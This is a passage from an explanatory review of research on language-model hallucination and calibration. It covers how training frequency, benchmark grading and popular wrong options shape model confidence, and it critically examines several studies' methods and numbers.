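The expected loss is 0.69 when q is 50% and 1.39 when q is 99%. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 70%, so the model does best when it is calibrated.

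The same reasoning applies to rare facts. A model with no information about someone's birthday gets its lowest average loss, 5.90, by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates. If it gives 90% to one arbitrary date, the average rises to 8.18, because that date is wrong 364 times out of 365. Albert Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, so the loss is lowest when the model gives almost all the probability to 14 March.

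A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, should therefore be sure about common facts and unsure about rare ones. Its confidence rises with frequency because its accuracy does, as the competence account predicts. But the loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model arrives at them, so a model could also reach the same probabilities by using familiarity as a proxy for accuracy.

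Real models never reach the lowest possible loss, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that one form of calibration requires much less. Suppose the statements to which a model gives more than some threshold probability make up 70% of what it generates but only 60% of the training text. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is still 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is the difference between the two shares, 0.10. A slightly smaller s would reduce the loss, so training has not finished. When it does finish, this gap, which Kalai and colleagues call δ, should be close to zero in any model flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

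This guarantee is weak because it covers only one threshold and only text like the training text. A model could satisfy it without learning anything, by giving every plausible statement the same tiny probability. Still, Kalai and colleagues point to evidence that base models are often well calibrated in practice. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but not after the reinforcement learning that followed.

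### Facts that appear only once

A calibrated base model will produce errors. The share of statements in the training text that are about someone mentioned only once is a good estimate of how often the next statement will be about someone new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If the text has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else, then about 20% of future birthday statements should be about people whose birthdays are not in the text.

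So about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to produce dates for such people about as often as real text does, and each guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate should therefore be at least about 20%. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

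where s is the share of statements that appear once, E is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of statements. With 100 million statements and a δ of zero, the bound is 18.0%. With a million, it is only 7.7%, so the 20% figure holds only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most 20.1% in the larger case, so the bound is nearly as tight as it could be.

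The share of facts that appear once in training matters because it indicates how many facts the model has not seen at all. The result does not mean that models get a fact wrong if they have seen it only once. A model may memorise those facts perfectly, as the calibrated algorithm does.

The proof assumes that answers are random and unrelated to one another, so nothing else in the data helps predict them. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but birthplaces do not, because a name often hints at a country. The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact is written in only one way, and that questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these last three assumptions fail.

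Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the result in controlled simulations, where errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. Repeating 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their errors. This is the trade-off in the formula, where more miscalibration (a larger δ) permits fewer errors.

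None of this predicts confident errors. The ideal model gives each possible date a probability of 1/365, so anyone who checked its token probabilities would know not to trust the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model answered each time, though the three different dates suggest that it had little confidence in any of them.

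### How grading can undo calibration

Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing to post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, and to the benchmarks developers use to measure progress. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

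As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with 80% confidence would lose a point on average by answering.

Grading answers only as right or wrong can also distort token probabilities. Suppose a base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which match the chances that each is correct. The model is right 38% of the time if it picks answers in those proportions and 50% of the time if it always picks the first. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers will therefore tend to push the first answer's probability towards 100%, although that answer is still right only half the time. Confidence rises most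 where it was lowest, which is usually on rare facts. This would help explain why confidence varies less with popularity than accuracy does in the data of Ni and colleagues, although they did not compare models before and after post-training.

Vempala, one of Kalai's coauthors, argued in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that punishing "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake destroys calibration. He described the work as entirely theoretical, however. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

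An earlier experiment supports the part of the argument about guessing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model under two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The first also took away 3 points for declining to answer, while the second took away none. On questions the pretrained model handled badly, the first scheme led to more guessing and the second to more abstention.

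### When the name is common and the fact is rare

As in the example of the 100 invented questions, confidence based only on familiarity can be calibrated on average and still fail on particular questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about famous people. It gets 912 of 950 right, but only 5 of the other 50, which ask for facts that few documents mention. If it gives every answer 91.7% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but overconfident by about 82 percentage points on the 50 rare facts.

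Training does push against this mistake, since the model would lower its loss by learning to treat the rare facts differently. But the push is weak because such facts seldom come up in the training text. The seen-once bound doesn't address the problem, because it treats every question as separate and doesn't account for a person about whom some facts are common and others rare.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model picks out a "key" in the prompt, such as a name or phrase, and then a "task", such as recalling a particular relation. In their theory, both choices depend on how often the key and the task occurred together in pretraining. Their example asks which physicist, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but so many documents link special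 relativity to Einstein that a model may answer Einstein, in effect ignoring the word "not".

In the theory, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one roughly equal the ratio of the two associations' pretraining frequencies times the ratio of how strongly each association leads to its answer. If the wrong association is nine times as common and the two are equally strong, the model assigns about 90% probability to the wrong answer. Its confidence then reflects how common the wrong association was in pretraining, even though the question rules that association out.

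This conclusion assumes that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two associations. A more general version lets the prompt shift them by a limited factor. If the wording of the question favours the right answer by four to one, the wrong answer still gets about 69% of the probability, but at ten to one the right answer is more likely. The theory therefore describes when frequency would mislead a model, but only experiments can show how often that happens.

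Hu and colleagues built two tests. The first has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, then one fact that rules one out, and the model has to choose between them. Separate questions check whether the model knows the decisive fact about each scientist. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, each in two settings and without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for one Gemini setting to 37.2% for DeepSeek without extended reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions, so comparisons between companies' models are not very reliable.

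Lack of knowledge explains only some of these errors. Claude with little reasoning answered both checking questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist for 19% of those pairs. Across the eight settings, between 36% and 80% of errors occurred even though the model had answered both checking questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, there were no errors in six of the eight settings.

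Fame did not explain the errors either. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page, and found that every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. This is evidence against the simplest form of the familiarity account, in which a model tends to choose the better-known name. But a model is also likely to know more about a famous scientist, which makes that person easier to rule out. The two effects may partly cancel, and Hu and colleagues did not measure pretraining frequencies, so the test can't isolate either effect.

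Three standard methods for measuring uncertainty, including checks on whether repeated answers agree, were barely better than chance at ranking a smaller model's right answers above its wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B). The methods did no better on the questions where the model had both facts available.

The second test has 500 everyday choices in which a habitual association points to the wrong action. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the model must choose whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Each question contains everything needed to answer it, so these errors do not come from missing facts. They fit the theory, but also any other explanation in which a model fails to use all the information in a question.

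### Experiments that control exposure

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted chosen texts into pretraining data a fixed number of times. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished base model on a smaller set of examples. Kang and colleagues also studied fine-tuning.

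| Experiment | What varied | What it measured | Was confidence measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Copies of each text, from 0 to 256 | Loss, accuracy, recall | No |
| Zucchet and colleagues | How often each invented person appears | Loss, accuracy, probability of the top token | Yes, for people in the training data against unseen people |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Share of fine-tuning facts the model did not know | Accuracy | No |
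| Kang and colleagues | Labels on fine-tuning questions the model handled badly | Answer probabilities; rates of right, wrong and "I don't know" answers | Yes, on multiple-choice questions |

Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between texts with different numbers of copies must be due to exposure. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the question sets, including PopQA. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text, and the same number of copies had less effect in models trained on 500 billion tokens.

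Memorisation also depended on when models saw the inserted texts. Models that saw them only during the first quarter of training retained little or nothing by the end. Models that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than models that saw them throughout. Two facts can therefore appear equally often in the training data and still be retained very differently.

The inserted biographies show that a model trained on a document cannot necessarily recall each fact in it. After training on sixteen copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography, but was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the person's name. The model also memorised some kinds of detail, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others in the same text.

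Another set of texts came from WinoGrande, a test made of sentences with a blank to fill. Many come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers. For example, in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big," the answer is "trophy," but changing "big" to "small" makes the answer "suitcase." Seeing one sentence of a pair made models do worse on the other than on sentences whose counterparts they had never seen. Wei and colleagues took the option with the lower loss as the model's answer, so in each error the model gave the wrong option the higher probability. They did not analyze how large that preference was, which would indicate how confident the errors were.

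Loss measures the probability a model assigns to the true text, so it cannot substitute here for confidence, which concerns whatever answer the model gives, including wrong ones. A fall in loss after 16 copies means that the model has learned the text, but not that its confidence in errors about related facts has changed.

### Confidence about people who do not exist

Zucchet and colleagues measured confidence more directly. They invented 64,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and current city, and trained a 44-million-parameter model on their biographies. The wording of the biographies changed each time, so the model could not succeed by memorising sentences.

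Learning happened in three stages. The model first learned the general pattern, such as which cities occur as birthplaces, and gave all 800 cities roughly equal probability for every person. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time before it started to learn facts about individuals. When some people appeared more often than others, this middle stage was shorter, but the model learned facts about the rarer people more slowly. In one run with 128,000 people, the 8,000 most common appeared eight times as often as the others. By the end, the model predicted the common people's details confidently and correctly but reached only about 50% accuracy on the rest.

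The researchers then tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. A calibrated model should give each possible birthplace a probability of 1/800, as this model did in the first stage. Instead, the model became overconfident about these people at about the same time as it began to learn facts about the people it had seen. Its loss on the unseen people rose above that of a model with no information about individuals, because it gave high probabilities to the wrong cities, universities and employers.

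This does not contradict the calibration argument, which covers only text like the training text. New people never appear in that text, so no part of the loss corrects the model's confidence about them. The model gave its top answer a lower probability on average for new people, so it had some signal of whether a person had appeared in training, but its confidence did not fall far enough.

This may be partly because a stranger's name is a new combination of familiar parts, much like the problems with a switched operator in Reder and Ritter's experiment. Each invented name combines a first and a middle name from a list of 900 with a last name from a list of 1,000. With 64,000 people in the training data, each first name belongs to about 70 of them. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that as a network of fixed size stores more people, its representations of their names move closer together, which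 makes strangers harder to distinguish from people it has learned about. They did not test this, and progressively increasing the number of people made no significant difference to the confidence measures.

The comparison also has only two levels, seen and unseen. Zucchet and colleagues varied how often people appeared, but did not report how the model's confidence in wrong answers changed with frequency. The familiarity account's main prediction is about that change.

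### Fine-tuning on facts a model lacks

In earlier work, Gekhman and colleagues studied what happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, each question many times and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

Gekhman and colleagues found that the model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and that its accuracy on other questions fell almost linearly as it learned the unknown ones. When they fine-tuned a model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, its accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly dropped to 55.8%. Stopping early kept it at 95.6%. They treat the loss of accuracy as a sign that the model invented more answers, but they did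 not measure whether it was more confident in those answers.

Sun and colleagues found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that after a model learns a new fact, it gives the words of the learned answer a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. This suggests that exposure to an answer can by itself raise a model's confidence in that answer, whatever the question.

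Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same questions but varied the answers it was trained to give to the difficult ones. In one version, these answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became harder for the model, its predictions moved towards an even spread in the first case and towards 50% B and 50% C in the second. So the fine-tuning data determined how confident the model was on questions it could not answer.

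Researchers trained one model to answer "I don't know" only to difficult trivia questions, and another to give that answer equally often but to questions chosen at random. The first model gave it more often as the questions became harder, while the second gave it at about the same rate regardless of difficulty. So the model had access to some information about which questions it could answer, and fine-tuning could connect that information to its responses.

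Kang and colleagues call such questions "unfamiliar", but they measured unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model answered them. They therefore varied whether the model could answer, not how familiar the question looked. The same is true of the unknown facts in Gekhman's experiment. A question with a famous name and an obscure answer would count as unfamiliar in both. These results show that a signal about competence can affect confidence, but not whether familiarity would override that signal.

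### From small models to deployed ones

The simplest training experiments least resemble the training of deployed models. The model in Zucchet's main experiment is tiny, and it learns about invented people whose six attributes are unrelated, without the patterns that let a model guess a real person's nationality from a name. The three stages of learning did appear in models with up to 400 million parameters and in another type of network. The confidence results come from a single run of the main model, and Zucchet and colleagues call them preliminary.

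Hubble is closer to real pretraining, but its largest training set has 500 billion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies of a text in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, so the true number may be lower. The direction of the effect probably carries over, but specific thresholds do not. Neither set of models went through the post-training that assistants receive. The fine-tuning experiments included a form of later training, but on models from 2023.

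Both pretraining experiments also leave out the case on which the two accounts disagree most, a rare fact about a common name. In Zucchet's data, every biography states all six facts about a person, so a common name never has a rare fact. Wei and colleagues likewise copied each inserted biography whole. A direct test would insert a name hundreds of times and one of its facts only once, then compare the model's confidence on that fact with its confidence on an equally rare fact about a rare name. This would be the training equivalent of Schwartz and Metcalfe's word-pair experiment.

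## Tests that change how familiar an answer is while the truth stays fixed

One way to test the effect of familiarity without controlling a model's pretraining data is to keep a multiple-choice question and its correct answer the same and change only how well known the wrong options are. Suppose a question asks where Ellen Gleditsch was born, and the correct answer is Mandal. In one version, the other options are Farsund, Flekkefjord and Lyngdal, which, like Mandal, are small places in southern Norway. In another, they are Oslo, Bergen and Trondheim. If a model picks Mandal in the first version but Oslo in the second, the difficulty of the fact cannot explain the change, because the fact is equally rare in both.

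If the familiarity account is right, a model should be more likely to choose a wrong option, and more confident in it, when that option is famous. If the competence account is right, a model that has retained the fact should choose Mandal both times, and a model that has not should be unsure. But a model that knows nothing about Gleditsch may sensibly guess the big city, as the smaller models seemed to do for basketball players. If most of the right answers in a test are obscure, guessing this way will look like a bias.

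### The same fact in two orders

The simplest test has no wrong answer options. If Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, then Raul has a sibling named Diego, and a model that accepts one sentence should accept the other. He, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* on four relations that hold in both directions: marriage, siblings, twinned towns and shared borders. They took the facts from Wikidata and counted how often each name occurs in Dolma, the 11-terabyte open corpus used to pretrain the OLMo models. About two-thirds of the entities occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

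They asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model about each fact in both orders, such as "Is A married to B?" and "Is B married to A?", and told it to answer yes or no. They repeated each question with up to 36 combinations of alternative names and credited the model if it said yes to any of them. The table shows the share of facts it accepted when one name occurred more than 100,000 times.

| Relation | Occurrences of the rarer name | Common name first | Rare name first |
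|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Marriage | 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| Marriage | 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Siblings | Up to 1,000 | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Siblings | 1,000 to 10,000 | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| Siblings | 10,000 to 100,000 | 84.3% | 83.6% |

These are facts that Wikidata records with the common name first. Facts recorded the other way round gave almost the same result, with 66.4% of marriages accepted when the common name came first and 42.1% when the rare one did. Wikidata's order therefore does not explain the gap. Name order made no significant difference when both names were common, and little difference for borders. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 showed a similar pattern, although outsiders do not know how much of their training text overlaps with Dolma.

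Both orders contain the same two names, so the model cannot be reacting only to the names' total familiarity. He et al. conjecture that well-known people more often appear as the subject of a sentence, and that a model reading from left to right therefore learns the fact better in that direction. They did not test this, but it would fit the earlier result that models can name a celebrity's parent much more often than they can name the celebrity when given the parent.

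Every statement in the experiment is true, so a model that said yes more readily whenever a sentence opened with a famous name would produce the same table. That model would also accept false siblings. Including false pairs would show whether the order changes what the model can recognise or only how readily it agrees, a distinction that Hanczakowski and colleagues drew for people. The experiment also counts answers and does not measure confidence, so *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025), a blog post from the model's developer, Ai2, goes further than the measurements when it describes the drop as one in confidence.

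### Six sets of wrong options

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured confidence on PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 multiple-choice questions they built from four existing collections. About 78% come from EntityQuestions, which asks simple questions about named entities, and 874 come from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers of varying popularity for each question. The team scored the popularity of every option by Wikipedia page views, scaled so that the most popular option in each question scored 1, and then made six versions of each question with different wrong options.

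They ran 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered with its most probable letter, and they recorded its token-probability confidence in that letter. The table gives averages over all the models and collections. The last column is the rank correlation between whether the model was right and how popular its chosen option was.

| Version | Wrong options | Accuracy | Correlation |
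|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% | −0.288 |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | −0.879 |
| Gradient | Three of decreasing popularity, all above the right answer | 42.4% | −0.754 |
| Direct contest | The most popular one and two of middling popularity | 40.1% | −0.570 |
| Reverse control | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | +0.193 |
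| None of the above | One very popular and two obscure, with "None of the above" correct | 14.5% | −0.475 |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically prefer popular wrong options to obscure right ones. They rely mainly on the correlations and on their abstract's figure that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the trap. That figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on MuSiQue, while the average across models and collections is 53.6%.

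### What the trap guarantees in advance

In the popular trap, every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so a model is correct only when it picks the least popular option. This produces the strong negative correlation almost regardless of what the model does. On MuSiQue, Falcon-7B answered 26.1% of the trap questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and Llama-3-8B answered 45.5% correctly, but both had a correlation of −0.868.

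The same problem affects the claim that the bias persists as models grow. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy in the trap rose from 37.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 57.8% at 32 billion, while the correlation weakened only from −0.895 to −0.845. Because the correlation is about as strong for a model that guesses as for one that is usually right, it cannot show whether larger models are less biased toward famous names.

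Accuracy is a better test because the design does not fix it in advance. On MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed, going from 44.9% with random options to 45.5% in the trap. On EntityQuestions, all 22 models did better in the trap, and some improved a lot, such as Phi-4, which rose from 59.4% to 73.4%. Abdallah and colleagues explain that a globally famous name may have little to do with the question and so be easier to rule out than an obscure but fitting one. This is plausible, but it would mean that the wrong options in the two versions differ in how well they fit the question as well as in how popular they are. GPT-4o's plausibility ratings correlated only weakly with popularity (about 0.2), which the team takes as evidence against this confound. Fame could still make wrong options more attractive, with the effect cancelled because those options are easier to rule out.

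The reverse control is inconclusive. When a question lacked three suitable candidates less popular than the right answer, the team used the baseline's random options instead. This must have happened often, because on MuSiQue the average popularity of the chosen options was 0.026 higher than that of the right answers, which would be impossible if the right answer had always been the most popular option.

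In the last version, models chose "None of the above" only 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. Abdallah and colleagues present this as a preference for fame over admitting uncertainty. But the other 55% of choices went to the two obscure names, or about 27% each if they split evenly, so models chose the famous name only somewhat more often than either obscure one. Most of the failure is a tendency to avoid "None of the above", and no version of the test pairs that option with obscure names alone.

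### Frontier and reasoning models

The later runs used stronger models on the 874 MuSiQue questions, and in these the trap did seem to lower accuracy. It fell from 70.1% to 64.5% for OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.65, weaker than for the small models, and Abdallah and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces the bias but does not remove it.

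If these results hold, they are the study's best evidence that famous options mislead models, because the questions and right answers stay the same. But the published numbers do not fit the design. In the trap, the right answer is the least popular of the four, so any choice from the more popular half is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 41.3% of the questions, yet the table puts 50.5% of its choices in that half. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 44.6%, yet the table puts 52.1% of its choices there. Unless these runs used different options or a different definition, some of the numbers must be wrong. The results also contain no confidence data, because these models' providers did not supply token probabilities and the team recorded only the letter each model chose.

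### Confidence in the trap

For its main result on confidence, the study sorted answers by the popularity of the chosen option. Average confidence was about 0.54 to 0.59 in the low (up to 0.3), medium, and high (above 0.7) popularity groups, while accuracy fell from 0.45 in the low group to 0.03 in the high group. An appendix table gives slightly different values, with accuracy peaking at 0.57 in the medium group instead of falling steadily. Abdallah and colleagues interpret the results as confidence staying high as familiarity misleads the model.

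The trap also causes most of this fall in accuracy. The right answer is always the least popular option, and popularity is measured relative to the most popular one, so a chosen option scoring above 0.7 is almost certain to be wrong. The result is still informative because confidence was about the same in the high-popularity group, which was 3% accurate, as in a group that was right nearly half the time.

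Pooling 22 models exaggerates this failure. Average confidence on the trap questions from MuSiQue ranged from 33% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 83% for Gemma-2-9B, which answered only 34% of them correctly. A few very confident and inaccurate models like this can hide what happens within the others. Within each model on EntityQuestions, confidence was lower when the chosen option was more popular for 21 of the 22 models, with correlations as strong as −0.39. Popular choices are wrong in the trap questions, so these models were somewhat less confident in their errors. In the reverse control, where popular choices are more often right, all 22 correlations were slightly positive. If confidence depended only on how popular the chosen option was, it would have risen with popularity in both versions.

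On MuSiQue the correlations in the trap were weaker, between −0.27 and +0.02, so confidence was of little use as a warning. Its questions are harder, and the models could answer fewer of them.

The design also allows a direct comparison of overconfidence between versions, which Abdallah and colleagues do not emphasise. The averages of their figures for the 22 models are below.

| Questions | Wrong options | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
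|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Random | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| EntityQuestions | All more popular than the right answer | 59% | 51% | 8 points |
| EntityQuestions | Reverse control | 55% | 45% | 11 points |
| MuSiQue | Random | 53% | 35% | 18 points |
| MuSiQue | All more popular than the right answer | 54% | 37% | 17 points |

When famous names replaced the original wrong options, confidence rose by one or two points, but accuracy rose at least as much. Overconfidence therefore shrank on EntityQuestions and stayed about the same on MuSiQue, whereas the familiarity account predicts that it would grow. The result does not support the claim that famous names inflated the models' confidence, but it does not refute the familiarity account either, because the wrong options also became easier to eliminate.

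### Questions the models could already answer

A model might choose a famous wrong option only because it does not know the right one. To check this, Abdallah and colleagues asked five models the MuSiQue questions without options, then looked at each model's trap results on the questions it had answered correctly.

| Model | Correct without options | Accuracy in the trap, all questions | Accuracy in the trap, questions answered without options |
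|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.5% | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.2% | 33.6% | 33.5% |
| Phi-4 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 29.5% | 31.1% | 42.0% |

Pooled over the five models, accuracy on the known questions was only 52%, so models often failed to pick an answer they had just produced themselves. Of the errors, 99.8% chose a more popular option, but this figure is uninformative because it should be 100% by design. Abdallah and colleagues do not report accuracy on the same questions with random options, so the errors could come from the multiple-choice format as easily as from the popularity of the wrong options. Gemma-2-9B's results point to the format. It was no more accurate on the known questions than on the rest, which suggests that the probabilities it gives to the four letters barely reflect whether it can produce the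 answer.

The team also found that about 29% of errors in the trap were on questions the same model answered correctly in the reverse control, and they take this as evidence that ignorance does not explain those errors. But changing the options makes answers flip in both directions. On EntityQuestions, 14.2% of answers were wrong in the trap and right in the reverse control. The accuracies of the two versions imply that about 21% were right in the trap and wrong in the reverse control.

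### A correction for popularity

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction called PopDebias, which treats a model's probabilities as partly reflecting how popular each option is and tries to divide that part out. A small regression first estimates how biased the model is on a given question, using the popularity of the options and the model's confidence. It learns this from a labelled sample, by default 10% of the questions. Each option's probability is then multiplied by a weight

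w = 1 − b × (option's popularity ÷ highest popularity in the question)

where b is the estimated bias. After rescaling the results to add up to 1, the method blends them with an even split over the four options, and blends more when the model is confident and the estimated bias is large. Their own worked example uses a bias of 0.732, which they get from a simpler formula that does not need the regression.

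| Option | Popularity | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.268 | 23.0% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.523 | 26.4% |
| C (right) | 0.35 | 20% | 0.722 | 28.4% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.682 | 22.2% |

The answer changes from A to C, and confidence drops from 40% to 28%. Across all models and collections, the correction raised accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. In the reverse control, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 45.8%.

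PopDebias's large gain may partly reflect the design of the trap. A rule that always chose the least popular option would get every trap question right without reading any of them, and PopDebias moves the model towards that rule. Accuracy also improved by seven points with random options, but PopMCQ keeps only questions for which at least three candidates are more popular than the right answer. Its right answers are therefore unusually obscure, so any penalty on popularity will tend to help. The same penalty could do harm in much of ordinary use, where the right answer is often the famous one. Ni and colleagues, who also used popularity to correct confidence, found that question popularity by itself added little.

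A prompt warning that popular options may be wrong had little effect, raising Llama-3-8B's accuracy in the trap by about three points and lowering Qwen2.5-7B's by about four.

### When a common association displaces a rare one

PopMCQ lists a popular wrong option alongside the right answer. A model may also give a popular wrong answer when the question lists no options. When asked which woman won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1963, it may name Marie Curie, who won in 1903, instead of Maria Goeppert Mayer, much as it may answer Einstein to the question about Fermi.

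Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one condition in a query dominates the others and the model's answer combines parts of different facts. This can happen even when everything in the training text is true. They found that such errors became more frequent as the popular condition outnumbered the unpopular one by a wider margin and as the description of the dominant condition grew longer. They also used this dominance to predict errors before the model produced them, with an F1 score (which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct) of up to 82%.

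*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) pretrained models from scratch on synthetic data to control how often each fact appeared. Each pair of facts had a shared part and a distinctive part, like the prize and the year in the Nobel example, and one fact appeared more often than the other. The models tended to give the more common fact in place of the rarer one. Unlike with the lists in PopMCQ, the researchers controlled exposure itself, so the result is good evidence that frequency can cause this kind of error.

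The theory of Hu and colleagues suggests that confidence in such answers can be high, but error rates do not test this, because the model may split its probability almost evenly between Curie and Goeppert Mayer and still answer Curie every time. Error rates also do not show how confident a model is when it gives the familiar solution to a changed puzzle. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to find the cause of confident errors about famous subjects.

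### Stability of judgments under fictional and invented statements

The studies above change what competes with the right answer. Two others test whether familiarity affects how firmly a model holds a judgment, which is related to confidence but not the same.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, put short statements before questions, such as a claim that the capital of Slovenia is Oz, and measured how much each statement changed the model's probabilities over possible answers. They averaged the change over 600 statements for each entity to get its susceptibility score. In the one model they studied closely, entities that appeared more often in the training data had lower scores, meaning that context changed the model's answers about them less. The score does not depend on whether the model's original answer was right, so a true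 correction could have little effect on a model's wrong answer about a famous person.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, changed the familiarity of the context instead. They tested 21 open models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings. They first recorded which true statements each model judged to be true. Then they put 100 other statements, presented as true, before each question and counted how many of those judgments the model dropped. Some of the added statements came from well-known fiction, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names that should be new to every model, such as one placing the city of Eustapor in Oklanian.

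The invented statements disrupted the models' judgments more than the fictional ones did. For city locations, the median model dropped 51% or 53% of its earlier judgments after reading invented statements, depending on how the researchers built the names, and 27% after reading fictional ones. For word meanings, it dropped 49% or 67% after invented statements and 34% after fictional ones. Far fewer judgments changed (under 8% in every domain) when the researchers instead retrained a probe on each model's internal activity, with the added statements relabelled as true.

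These results concern whether models keep a yes-or-no judgment, and Dies and colleagues do not report how confident the models were in the judgments they dropped. The study also varied the familiarity of the surrounding text, not of the statement being judged. A hundred sentences about places that do not exist may make a model more likely to answer that the next statement is "neither true nor false", one of its three options, and the analysis counts that answer as a dropped judgment.

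## Altered versions of familiar problems

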